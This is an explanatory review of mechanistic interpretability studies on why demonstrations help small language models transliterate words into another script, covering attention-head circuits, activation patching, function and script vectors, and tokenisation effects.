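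Examples don't change the weights, so the machinery for every in-context ability trivially exists in advance. Wessel makes the more specific claim that the same attention heads should perform the task with one demonstration as with ten, and that further demonstrations should mainly strengthen those heads' effect on the answer. If so, a small model's failure would come from a weak signal rather than a missing ability.

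A steadily growing signal can produce a sudden change in the answer. Suppose that for the query *rim*, the logit of Latin *r* starts 3 above that of Cyrillic р, and each demonstration adds 2 to the logit of р. If these are the only two candidates, the log-odds of р go from −3 with no demonstrations to −1 with one and +1 with two, and its probability rises from 5% to 27% to 73%. A model that always writes the most probable token fails with one demonstration and succeeds with two, even though the second demonstration activates no new circuit.

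### Fitting a predictor to the examples

Other accounts give the demonstrations a larger role. They hold that in the forward pass, a single run over the prompt, the model fits a new predictor to the demonstrations and applies it to the query. The best-known version is *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022), which showed that one attention layer can reproduce a step of gradient descent.

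Their predictor multiplies an input vector *x* by a matrix *W*. Given *N* demonstrations, each with an input *x*_i and an output *y*_i, one step of gradient descent on the squared error changes *W* by

Δ*W* = (*η* ÷ *N*) · Σ (*y*_i − *W* *x*_i) *x*_iᵀ

where *η* sets the size of the step. If *W* starts at zero, the prediction for the query after this step is

prediction = (*η* ÷ *N*) · Σ *y*_i (*x*_i · *x*_query)

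This has the form of an attention head. The product *x*_i · *x*_query measures how similar a demonstration is to the query, and the head copies *y*_i from that demonstration. The match is exact only for linear attention, which leaves out the softmax that makes attention weights add up to 1. The model's own weights stay fixed, and *W* exists only implicitly, in the layer's output.

Suppose a model has already divided mir → мир and dom → дом into six letter pairs and gives each letter a vector orthogonal to the others. For the query letter r, only the pair r/р contributes to the sum, so the prediction is р. For z, every product is zero, so the step gives no prediction. If *W* started with the correct Russian mapping, it would produce no errors on the demonstrations, and the step would leave it unchanged. In this simple form, gradient descent could explain why demonstrations help with *rim*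 but not why they help with *zima*. If the letter vectors overlapped, the step could also affect the prediction for z, but there is no obvious reason why this would favour з.

The evidence for the account is strong in the setting it describes. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step. After they corrected for scale, averaging the trained weights with their hand-built ones did not increase the error. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that this solution minimises the training loss for one such layer on linear regression. When inputs and outputs arrived as separate tokens, as they do in a real prompt, the transformer needed one layer to join each output to its input and another to take the step.

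Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a model trained on ordinary text. They found that demonstrations and gradient descent changed its output probabilities differently, and concluded that the equivalence between the two processes remains an open hypothesis. Newer support still comes mainly from purpose-built models. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) report that transformers trained from scratch learn solutions consistent with mirror descent, a related optimisation method.

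The gradient-step account partly overlaps with amplification, because a layer that takes gradient steps is also a fixed mechanism that the demonstrations activate. The accounts differ in where the mapping comes from. A fitted predictor gets the r/р pair from the prompt, while an amplified transliteration circuit gets it from the weights.

### Three stages for completing a pattern

The circuit that Wessel studied comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their main task was to complete ABA and ABB patterns of arbitrary words, as in Wessel's study. An ABA prompt with two demonstrations might be:

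lamp tree lamp / coin road coin / fish door

The answer is "fish". Under the ABB rule, the demonstrations would be "lamp tree tree" and "coin road road", and the answer would be "door". Ordinary induction can't solve this, because "door" has not appeared earlier in the prompt. Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads do it in sequence:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each demonstration. At the second "lamp", they record that this word repeats the first position, which amounts to labelling it A.
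2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to the third word of each demonstration. They predict that the next label is also A.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that holds the label A in the unfinished pattern, and raise the logit of "fish".

To find the first two groups, Yang and colleagues patched activations between prompts with different rules but the same answer. Swapping the first two words of every pattern above gives "tree lamp lamp / road coin coin / door fish". This prompt follows ABB, and its answer is still "fish". Patching a head from this prompt into the original should therefore make no difference if the head carries only the word "fish". If the head carries the label B, the patch should change the original answer from "fish" to "door".

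In Llama-3.1 70B, which completed 95% of patterns correctly with two demonstrations, this kind of patch worked where expected, in early layers at the third word of each demonstration and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Across 13 models, the evidence was robust in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families but inconclusive in GPT-2.

The first version of the study, which tested only a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, also included ablations. As Yang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads of any one group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had a similar effect only when almost all were gone.

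Despite their name, the symbolic induction heads have little in common with ordinary induction heads. Across the model's heads, symbolic induction scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with ordinary induction scores. Their correlation with function-vector scores was 0.82, so the middle stage probably consists largely of the heads that produce function vectors. The labels in this stage weren't perfectly abstract, since the heads' outputs also reflected which words the prompt contained.

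### The same heads from one example to ten

It is hard to watch an ability develop in a model that is already 95% accurate with two demonstrations, so Wessel turned to three smaller models. On ABA patterns, Gemma 2-2B was right 1% of the time with no demonstrations, 17% with one, 93% with four and 99% with ten. With one demonstration, Llama 3.1-8B reached 60% and Qwen3-4B 27%.

Wessel scored every head with one, two, four and ten demonstrations, using patches designed by Yang and colleagues. In Gemma, the ranking of heads stayed fairly stable, but their effects grew considerably. Each time the number of demonstrations increased, at least four of the top five symbolic induction heads stayed in the top five, and the same was true of retrieval heads. On ABB patterns, the leading symbolic induction head's score rose from 0.9 with one demonstration to 7.4 with ten, and the leading retrieval head's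 score rose from 1.3 to 7.0.

Qwen3-4B fits the account less well. Only one symbolic induction head stayed in its top five as demonstrations were added, and that head's score rose from 2.2 with one demonstration to 3.5 with two, then fell to 1.7 with ten. Wessel suggests the effect may have spread across more heads. That would still be a change in how the model does the task, which "amplification" describes only loosely.

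These scores also come only from prompts that the models answered correctly, and Gemma got most ABA prompts wrong with one demonstration. The scores therefore show that the circuit was at work when the models succeeded, but they don't show whether it produced the right signal too weakly when the models failed.

### Patching ten examples into none

The patching experiments included the failed cases. Wessel copied activations from prompts with ten demonstrations into a prompt containing only the unfinished pattern, such as "fish door". Abstraction heads could not be patched because this prompt had no demonstrations. In Gemma, that left seven symbolic induction heads and nine retrieval heads, out of 208 heads in the model.

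The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the donor's rule. The donors ended in the same unfinished pattern as the target prompt in every column of figures except the fourth.

| Model and rule | No patch | Both groups | Symbolic induction only | Same heads, donor with other words | Retrieval only | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B, ABA | 1.0 | 56.0 | 31.0 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 0.5 |
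| Gemma 2-2B, ABB | 7.5 | 72.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 42.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, ABA | 2.5 | 72.0 | 35.5 | 38.5 | 48.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, ABB | 1.0 | 84.5 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 45.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, ABA | 0.0 | 44.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 15.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, ABB | 2.5 | 85.0 | 51.5 | 26.5 | 60.0 | 3.5 |

Patching both groups had a large effect in every model, while patching random heads did almost nothing. Switching to a donor for the rival rule also switched the answer.

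However, some of this effect may come from transferring the finished answer rather than the rule. If an ABA donor ends in "fish door", its retrieval heads may already carry the answer, "fish". The rival-rule donors don't exclude this, because an ABB donor with the same ending would carry its own answer, "door". Wessel argues that the 17.5% for retrieval heads in Gemma is too low for simple copying of the answer. But in Llama and Qwen, patching retrieval heads alone worked better than patching symbolic induction heads alone.

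Donors with entirely different words can't supply either answer. In Llama, symbolic induction heads from these donors worked about as well as those from matching donors, which is good evidence that the heads carried the rule. In Gemma, the heads kept most of their effect. In Qwen, they kept about half of it on ABB, but on ABA they had little effect even with matching donors.

With one demonstration in the target prompt, Wessel could patch all three groups of heads. Accuracy on ABA rose from 17% to 88% in Gemma, from 60% to 95% in Llama and from 27% to 96% in Qwen. Patching only the abstraction heads barely helped Gemma, but it raised Llama to 82% and Qwen to 57%. Llama and Qwen therefore seem to struggle with a single demonstration partly at the first stage, where the model works out what the demonstration has in common with the rule.

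### A vector that still needs the retrieval heads

Wessel also built a function vector for each rule from the outputs of 29 heads in Gemma, averaging over many correctly answered 10-shot prompts so that no single answer dominated. Wessel multiplied the vector by 25 and added it to prompts without demonstrations, then repeated the test with some heads set to zero.

| Condition | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
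| No vector | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Vector | 86.0% | 88.5% |
| Vector, symbolic induction heads removed | 65.0% | 89.0% |
| Vector, retrieval heads removed | 13.0% | 28.5% |
| Random vector of the same size | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The vector fully replaced the symbolic induction heads on ABB and partly replaced them on ABA. It was of little use without the retrieval heads, which were still needed to find the word that fit the rule. Although the vector was unnaturally strong, this is the clearest evidence in the study that Gemma has a working later stage that demonstrations normally drive.

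For transliteration, the equivalent of the retrieval stage would be the part of the model that turns r into р. It would have to get р from the weights, whereas the retrieval heads only copy a word already in the prompt. A second task in Wessel's study, letter puzzles such as *a b c* → *a b d*, is somewhat closer to transliteration because the model needs to know the alphabet to produce the changed letter. In Gemma, the leading symbolic induction and retrieval heads were the same as for word patterns, and their scores again rose with more demonstrations, but the leading abstraction heads were different. Wessel didn't patch between prompts with different numbers of demonstrations on this task, so the results support the view that the circuit is stable but don't show that it can work without examples.

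### An unfinished pattern and a named task

The ten demonstrations in a donor run establish the rule before Wessel copies anything. A successful patch therefore shows that later heads can use the rule when it reaches them, but not that the model had inferred it, even weakly, when given only "fish door".

Nothing in "fish door" indicates whether the first or the second word should come next, so the task has no right answer until a demonstration gives the rule. Gemma's score of 1% reflects this missing information, which the first demonstration supplies rather than amplifies.

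The instruction "Write rim in Cyrillic" names its task, so the better comparison is an ABA prompt with one demonstration. That prompt contains enough to identify the rule if ABA and ABB are the only options, yet Gemma usually got it wrong. The rise from 17% to 88% is therefore more relevant to a failed transliteration instruction than the rise from 1% to 56%.

Amplification would predict that the instruction alone produces a small version of the signal that demonstrations produce. Researchers could measure this for a given head. Let *d*_k be the difference between its average output on prompts for transliteration into Russian and on prompts for translation into Russian, both with an instruction and *k* demonstrations. The strength of the signal relative to its value with ten demonstrations is then

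strength_k = (*d*_k · *d*_10) ÷ (*d*_10 · *d*_10)

Values of 0.2 with no demonstrations, 0.5 with one and 0.8 with two would fit amplification. A value near zero until the first demonstration would suggest that the instruction did not reach this head at all. The translation prompts again control for a general preference for Cyrillic.

Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and demonstrations act through partly different attention heads. This suggests that demonstrations do more than strengthen the signal from an instruction, which gives some reason to expect a mixed result.

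### How training data selects a circuit

Whether the weights contain a mapping that demonstrations can call up depends on training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studied this in a two-layer transformer that predicted the next symbol in a sequence, using a set of ten symbols. Each training sequence followed one of *K* Markov chains, which are tables giving the probability of each possible next symbol based on the current one. Raising *K* made the training data more diverse.

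The model could predict the next symbol by counting what had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, which works for any table, including one absent from training. It could also identify which of the *K* training tables had produced the sequence and use that table's stored probabilities. This needs a shorter sequence, but it works only if the table is in the weights.

Gibson and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each strategy. An induction head did the counting. For identification, the model used what they call a task recognition head, which combines attention with both of the model's MLPs:

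*φ*_n = (1 ÷ *n*) · Σ *λ*(*s*_(i−1), *s*_i)

prediction = *ψ*(*s*_n, *φ*_n)

The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols as a vector *λ*. Attention in the second layer averages these vectors into a task vector, *φ*_n, which the second MLP, *ψ*, combines with the current symbol, *s*_n, to make the prediction. When Gibson and colleagues patched the task vector from a sequence that followed one table into a sequence that followed another, the model predicted according to the first table. The probabilities were already in the weights, and the sequence only determined which ones the model used.

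Which circuit the model used depended on *K*:

| Number of tables in training | Circuit for using pairs of symbols |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Task recognition |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Induction at first, then task recognition after long enough training |
| Above about 7,000 | Induction |

The lower threshold depends on which develops first, memorisation of the tables or the induction head. Memorisation takes longer when there are more tables, while the induction head forms at about the same speed regardless of their number. Nguyen and Nallamala (2025), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, likewise attribute the shift to differences in learning speed. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by slowing the formation of the induction head, which roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by telling the model which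 table each sequence came from, raised the threshold about tenfold.

The upper threshold seems to reflect limited capacity. In a simplified version of the recognition circuit, removing one hidden layer from the final MLP lowered the threshold by a factor of ten. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because a model near the threshold takes so long to memorise its tables that it is hard to tell whether it ever will.

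Taken literally, this would mean smaller models store fewer mappings and have to learn more from the prompt. Pan and colleagues found the opposite in classification, where small language models could recognise tasks but not learn new ones. The toy results can't settle this, because a small language model may also lack the capacity or training to form a good general-purpose learning circuit.

The study also suggests that a task vector does not always select something stored. With enough dimensions and diverse enough training data, the stripped-down recognition circuit could predict sequences from tables it had never seen, without an induction head. Its task vector then carried the statistics of the new table. In the full model's memorising phase, by contrast, the vectors appeared to represent how probable each stored table was, which is broadly consistent with the Bayesian account of task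 recognition.

*Adaptive inference and function vectors in deep transformers* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) proposes a theory in which deeper models use function vectors to infer the context at finer and finer scales. In transliteration, a model might first infer the task and then the romanisation standard.

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) first described the phases that Gibson and colleagues explain. It argues that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms and that universal claims about it may be impossible. Different transliteration tasks could easily use different algorithms. A few ways of romanising Russian recur often in ordinary text, which should favour storing them, so two demonstrations may only need to select a mapping for *zima*. An arbitrary letter code would require a circuit that learns pairs from the prompt. A small model may have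 no stored mapping for a script that barely occurs in its training data, in which case demonstrations would have nothing to amplify.

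## Choosing the script and producing the letters

To start the answer рим correctly, a model has to favour Cyrillic letters over Latin ones, and р over the other Cyrillic letters. If each letter is one token, the probability of р is the product of these two preferences:

P(р) = P(Cyrillic) × P(р | Cyrillic)

Suppose that a small model given only an instruction assigns Cyrillic letters 5% of the total probability, and that р gets 80% of that share. Then р has a probability of 4%, and the model will probably write *rim*. If two demonstrations raise the Cyrillic share to 95% and change nothing else, the probability of р rises to 76%. Another model might already assign Cyrillic 95% but р only a fifth of that, or 19%. Demonstrations would help that model only by improving its choice of letter.

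### Latin spellings in the middle of the model

Some evidence suggests that models work out the spelling before they settle on the script. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to examine Llama-2 7B as it translated French *porte* ("door") into Hindi. Between layers 20 and 29, the lens intermittently showed fragments of *darwaza*, the Hindi word in Latin letters, before the Devanagari spelling appeared. They call this latent romanisation.

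To measure it, they checked each layer every time the model produced a token. A step counts as romanised if the lens gives some fragment of the romanised answer a probability above 0.1. The latent fraction of a layer is then

latent fraction = average over words of (romanised steps ÷ all steps)

If a word takes four tokens and a Latin fragment passes the threshold at one of them, that word contributes 0.25.

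In the last ten layers of Gemma-2 9B, Saji and colleagues found latent romanisation in six languages (Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian) but not in Chinese. It was rare at the start of a word, where the latent fraction was at most 0.01 for the first token in most languages, against up to 0.2 for the last. The model commits to a script at the first token, so the lens detects little romanisation at the step most important to that choice.

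Saji and colleagues had models translate a word, repeat it or fill a gap in a sentence. Gurgurov and colleagues applied the same measure to transliteration. They gave models five demonstrations and then asked for about 130 Malayalam words in Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic or Greek letters. In the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Latin fragments appeared for all five scripts, and more often than in Saji and colleagues' tasks. When the larger Llama-2-13B wrote the Malayalam word for "tiger", *kaduva*, in Devanagari, the lens showed *ka*, *adu* and *va* first.

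Malayalam is a good source language. When a model converts *rim* into рим, Latin letters in its middle layers could be left over from the query. But the Malayalam word and its Devanagari spelling contain no Latin letters, so the model can't have copied *ka* from either. It may have worked out the sounds in a roughly Latin form and converted them in its last layers. A small model that failed at that conversion would write *rim* instead of рим.

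The lens can't confirm this, because the middle layers might represent sounds in no particular script, and the lens might display them as Latin because Latin tokens are so common in the training data. Neither study removed the Latin forms to see whether the answer got worse.

#### How much the two scripts share

Saji and colleagues used patching to test whether models represent a word's meaning in the same way in Devanagari and Latin letters. They took Gemma-2 9B's activations for a Hindi word and patched them into a prompt that asked for the Italian translation of a different word. The model could then produce the Italian for the Hindi word, with almost the same probabilities for either script.

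Smaller models may link the two scripts less well. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) compared the Latin and Cyrillic versions of 30 Serbian sentences, using sparse autoencoders to list the features active at the end of each sentence. Karne measured overlap as the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either.

| Model | Same sentence in both scripts | Unrelated sentences in different scripts |
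|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.50 | about 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.65 | about 0.21 |

In the model with 270 million parameters, two spellings of one sentence shared only slightly more features than two unrelated sentences did. Karne didn't test whether the shared features affect the model's output.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found a sharper separation between native and romanised text in Llama-3.2-1B. Among units active mainly for one language, the two kinds of text mostly activated different ones, with an overlap usually below 0.3. Romanised text also shared almost none of these units with English. The same separation appeared in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

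This counts against the idea that a model simply treats romanised Hindi as a kind of English. A small model's knowledge of *zima* may therefore be only loosely connected to its knowledge of зима, in which case choosing the right script would not be enough to get the right letters. The result doesn't rule out a shared representation of meaning, though, because the method excludes units that respond to many languages, which is where one would expect to find it.

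### A vector that switches the script

Gurgurov and colleagues also changed the script directly by adding their script vector at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B while it answered 70 new questions in Hindi or Arabic. They built the vector from 900 sentences in both scripts, so it can't contain the answer to any particular question.

A moderate strength switched the script of most answers and largely preserved their meaning. For example, when asked in Devanagari how to manage time better, the model answered in romanised Hindi. Switching from Latin to native script worked almost perfectly at low strengths, while the reverse was less reliable.

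They next averaged the Hindi and Arabic vectors and tried the result on other languages. It pushed answers towards Latin script in most of them, including languages written in Cyrillic, Greek and Thai letters. When they used it to push answers away from Latin, the answers did not all move towards the same script. Polish answers sometimes shifted towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai and French towards Arabic.

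The vector therefore seems to separate Latin from all other scripts without specifying which of them to use. That would not be enough for *rim*, where something else in the prompt has to indicate Cyrillic. An instruction can name the script, but мир and дом also show some of its letters.

### Five heads in the upper layers

To find where the model chooses the script, Gurgurov and colleagues patched one attention head at a time between native and romanised versions of 50 sentences. They measured the effect on the script margin:

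margin = log Σ e^(logit of each native-script token) − log Σ e^(logit of each Latin token)

The margin shows which script the model favours, regardless of which letter it writes. Patching native-script activations into the Latin version had a large effect in a few heads, and the five strongest were in layers 20 to 30 of the model's 32. Patching Latin activations into the native-script version had much smaller effects, and no head stood out.

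They then patched those five heads while the model answered questions. The table gives the share of Hindi answers that changed script.

| Direction | Patched at the first token only | Patched at every token |
|---|---|---|
| Latin to Devanagari | 36% | 100% |
| Devanagari to Latin | 4% | 77% |

Five random heads never changed the script, and the three strongest alone weren't enough to switch it to Devanagari. The gap between the two columns also shows that the model often has to keep receiving the signal as it writes, not only at the start. Demonstrations that affected only the first letter might therefore produce a word that begins in Cyrillic and ends in Latin.

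The difference between the two rows suggests that Latin is the model's default script. Zeroing the ten strongest heads turned a fifth of the Devanagari answers into Latin but no Latin answers into Devanagari. If the signal is missing, the model would therefore tend to write the word in Latin letters, as in the answer *rim*.

The researchers found mostly the same heads whether they searched with Hindi or Arabic, and these heads also worked for most of the five other languages. When they patched activations into ten heads found using Arabic, the model answered a request for a poem in romanised Russian with one in Cyrillic. However, the patched activations came from Russian prompts, so the heads may pass on the choice of Cyrillic without making it.

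Switching the script doesn't correct the content. Given the request "tell me a short story" in romanised Marathi, the unpatched model began describing a recipe. With the heads patched, it answered in Devanagari but described something supposedly popular in Gujarat instead of telling a story.

Demonstrations might help a small model by activating heads like these, but the experiments didn't test that. Every logit-lens prompt contained five demonstrations, so those results don't show what changes without them. The questions used to test the heads contained no demonstrations and didn't ask for transliteration. All the models had at least 8 billion parameters, and the exact heads differed between models.

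The donor prompts in the head experiment were the same questions written in the other script, so the patched heads could have carried some of the answer's wording as well as its script. The averaged vector could not have carried that wording. For transliteration, a donor with a different query would help separate the effect of the wording from that of the script.

### Demonstrations that affect language and meaning separately

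*Translation Heads* examines the role of demonstrations more directly, although its task is translating sentences. The researchers gave Gemma-3-12B five translated pairs, then either replaced each answer with a correct translation into some other language or kept the right language but substituted unrelated sentences. By patching heads from intact prompts into the altered ones, they found which heads carried the missing information.

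The two kinds of damage pointed to largely different heads, with an overlap of only 0.13 among the top 5% on each list. The researchers gave the model a sentence with no instruction or demonstrations and added the average outputs of 1% of the heads from each list. The model translated about as well as it did with a written instruction. Adding the outputs from only one list worked much worse, so the model needed information about both the language and the task of preserving the meaning.

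English played the same role here as Latin script did in the other study. With the language heads removed, the model could no longer translate reliably out of English and mixed several languages within a sentence, but it still kept to English when translating into English.

The same heads stood out with a single demonstration, but patching had little effect without demonstrations. This is good evidence that demonstrations can control the form and content of an answer through different parts of a model. It can't show that some heads control script separately from language, because changing from French to Russian changes both.

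The design would apply quite easily to transliteration. One prompt could spell the words correctly in the wrong scripts, such as mir → μιρ in Greek letters and dom → დომ in Georgian. Another could keep Cyrillic but shuffle the answers, giving mir → дом and dom → мир. Heads that correct the output only for the first prompt would encode the choice of Cyrillic, and heads that correct it only for the second would encode the task or the letter pairs.

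### Small speech models that can spell but use the wrong script

The best evidence that script control can fail by itself in a small model comes from speech recognition. Shim, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech-to-text models, in *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration*. Serbian can be written in Latin or Cyrillic letters, and the smaller Whisper models mostly use Latin.

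The researchers tried two ways of getting the model to write Cyrillic. They either put a Cyrillic sentence meaning "This is a Serbian sentence" in the text prompt or added a script vector at every layer of the decoder. To score the output, they divided the edit distance by the length of the longer string and subtracted the result from 1, so a perfect answer scores 1. They ignored characters outside the target script.

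| Whisper model | Latin, with prompt | Cyrillic, no prompt | Cyrillic, with prompt | Cyrillic, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (39 million parameters) | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Base (74 million) | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Small (244 million) | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Medium (769 million) | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The tiny model's Latin score is a rough measure of how well it recognises the words. With the vector, its Cyrillic score came close to that level, so it must already have been able to spell many of the words in Cyrillic, even though the prompt didn't get it to do so. In the medium model, the prompt worked better than the vector.

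The vector came from ten recordings for which prompting had worked reasonably well in both scripts. A vector from a single recording did nearly as well (0.50 in the tiny model). The prompt can therefore sometimes produce the signal that the vector strengthens, which fits the amplification account.

However, the prompt was a single sentence rather than a set of solved examples, so the experiment doesn't show that demonstrations would have worked where the prompt failed. Whisper also takes audio as input, so it can go from sound to Cyrillic without reading *r* or doing the letter mapping that *rim* requires.

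The sound of a word affects how a speech model spells it. When Shim and colleagues made the large-v2 model write Italian in Cyrillic, it wrote *che*, pronounced "ke", as ке. The reference spelling was цхе, because it came from an automatic converter that worked letter by letter. The model scored 0.43 on Italian, up from 0.01 with a prompt, but some of its apparent errors were reasonable spellings of the sound. A study of text transliteration could also count reasonable spellings as errors if its reference used only one convention.

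### What a token reveals about its letters

Choosing the right script doesn't help if the model can't identify the letters it has to convert. If *rim* is a single token, the model has to recover r, i and m from what it learned in training.

Models learn a good deal about spelling this way. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, showed that the embeddings of RoBERTa and GPT-2 contain enough information to spell up to a third of their vocabularies. In *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know* (2022), a classifier used GPT-J's token representations to detect whether a token contains a given letter, with an F1 score of 93.7 out of 100. But a transliterator also has to know the order of the letters, since *rim* and *mir* contain the same ones.

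In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested whether models can produce a word's letters in order. They showed each model a few words spelled out with spaces between the letters, then asked it to spell another. All the test words were single tokens of at least five lowercase letters. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of them perfectly, and Amber-6.7B spelled 58.86%. Models of about 3 billion parameters did so badly in preliminary trials that Hiraoka and Inui left them out. Some small models may therefore fail at transliteration because they cannot spell out the original word, even before they have to produce Cyrillic letters.

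They also trained classifiers to read letters from the models' activations. In three of the four models, the classifiers could identify the first letter from the embedding more than 80% of the time, but later letters were harder to read. In LLaMA3-8B, when the model was about to write each letter, that letter became much easier to read about 45% of the way through the layers. This could make it hard to learn letter pairs from demonstrations. If a model can't separate the letters of *mir* until halfway through its layers, it has few left in which to match them with мир and apply the result to *rim*. Selecting a mapping it has already learned would require less of this work.

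Tokenisers split words more finely in some scripts than in others. In *EXECUTE*, Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2025) tested models on twelve tasks, such as spelling a word or swapping two of its letters, with four solved examples in each prompt. Five of the tasks involved whole words instead of letters. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of three of the smaller models.

| Language | Characters per token | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
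|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.05 | 61.9 | 64.8 | 62.1 |
| Russian | 2.14 | 51.0 | 53.6 | 52.1 |
| Hindi | 1.31 | 43.8 | 47.9 | 43.5 |
| Amharic | 0.48 | 75.7 | 80.5 | 41.9 |

Most Amharic letters take three tokens, one for each byte, so the token boundaries show where each letter begins and ends. Llama and Gemma did best in Amharic, but Qwen did worst there, and Hindi scores were low despite short tokens, so exposing the letters is evidently not enough for high scores.

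Another factor may be a bias towards real words. In a test by Edman and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 swapped letters correctly in only 12.7% of ordinary English words. Accuracy rose to 29.0% when the researchers split the same kind of text into bytes, and to 98.3% when they replaced the Latin letters with Amharic ones. They suspect that models have this bias and that unfamiliar text weakens it. In transliteration, the same bias could help a model write зима but make it less likely to write щюф, the answer in the invented alphabet.

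Tokenisation can also make the output harder to produce. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) reports that one 37-character sentence in Odia, an Indian language with its own script, takes 21 tokens with one tokeniser and 99 with another. One widely used vocabulary contains no Odia letters, so a model that uses it has to build each letter from three bytes. In scripts such as Devanagari, vowel signs attach to a preceding consonant, and *Type-Driven Tokenization for Brahmic Scripts* (2026) points out that standard tokenisers often produce fragments that are not valid written sequences. A demonstration written as a list of letter pairs may therefore reach the model as tokens that don't line up with the letters they are paired with.

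### The missing comparison

No published study appears to trace how a small model transliterates the same words with and without demonstrations. *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of transliteration in language technology, notes that little work has applied transliteration to models that predict text one token at a time, the type discussed here. Gurgurov and colleagues likewise say that there is little research on how text models choose a script.

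Researchers could fill the gap by measuring the two probabilities in the formula for р, P(Cyrillic) and P(р | Cyrillic), in a small model given the same instruction with zero, one, two and four demonstrations. To cover whole words, they would repeat the measurement at each letter, supplying the correct text up to that point. If only P(Cyrillic) rose, the demonstrations would mainly be helping the model choose the script. If P(р | Cyrillic) rose too, they would also be helping it with the task or the letters.

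The researchers would then have to find that model's own script heads and patch their outputs from few-shot prompts with other queries into the instruction-only prompt. If the answer changed from *rim* to рим, the model could already produce the right letters and needed the demonstrations only to select the script. If it wrote Cyrillic but chose the wrong letters, while real demonstrations gave рим, the demonstrations would also have to be affecting the answer through other parts of the model.
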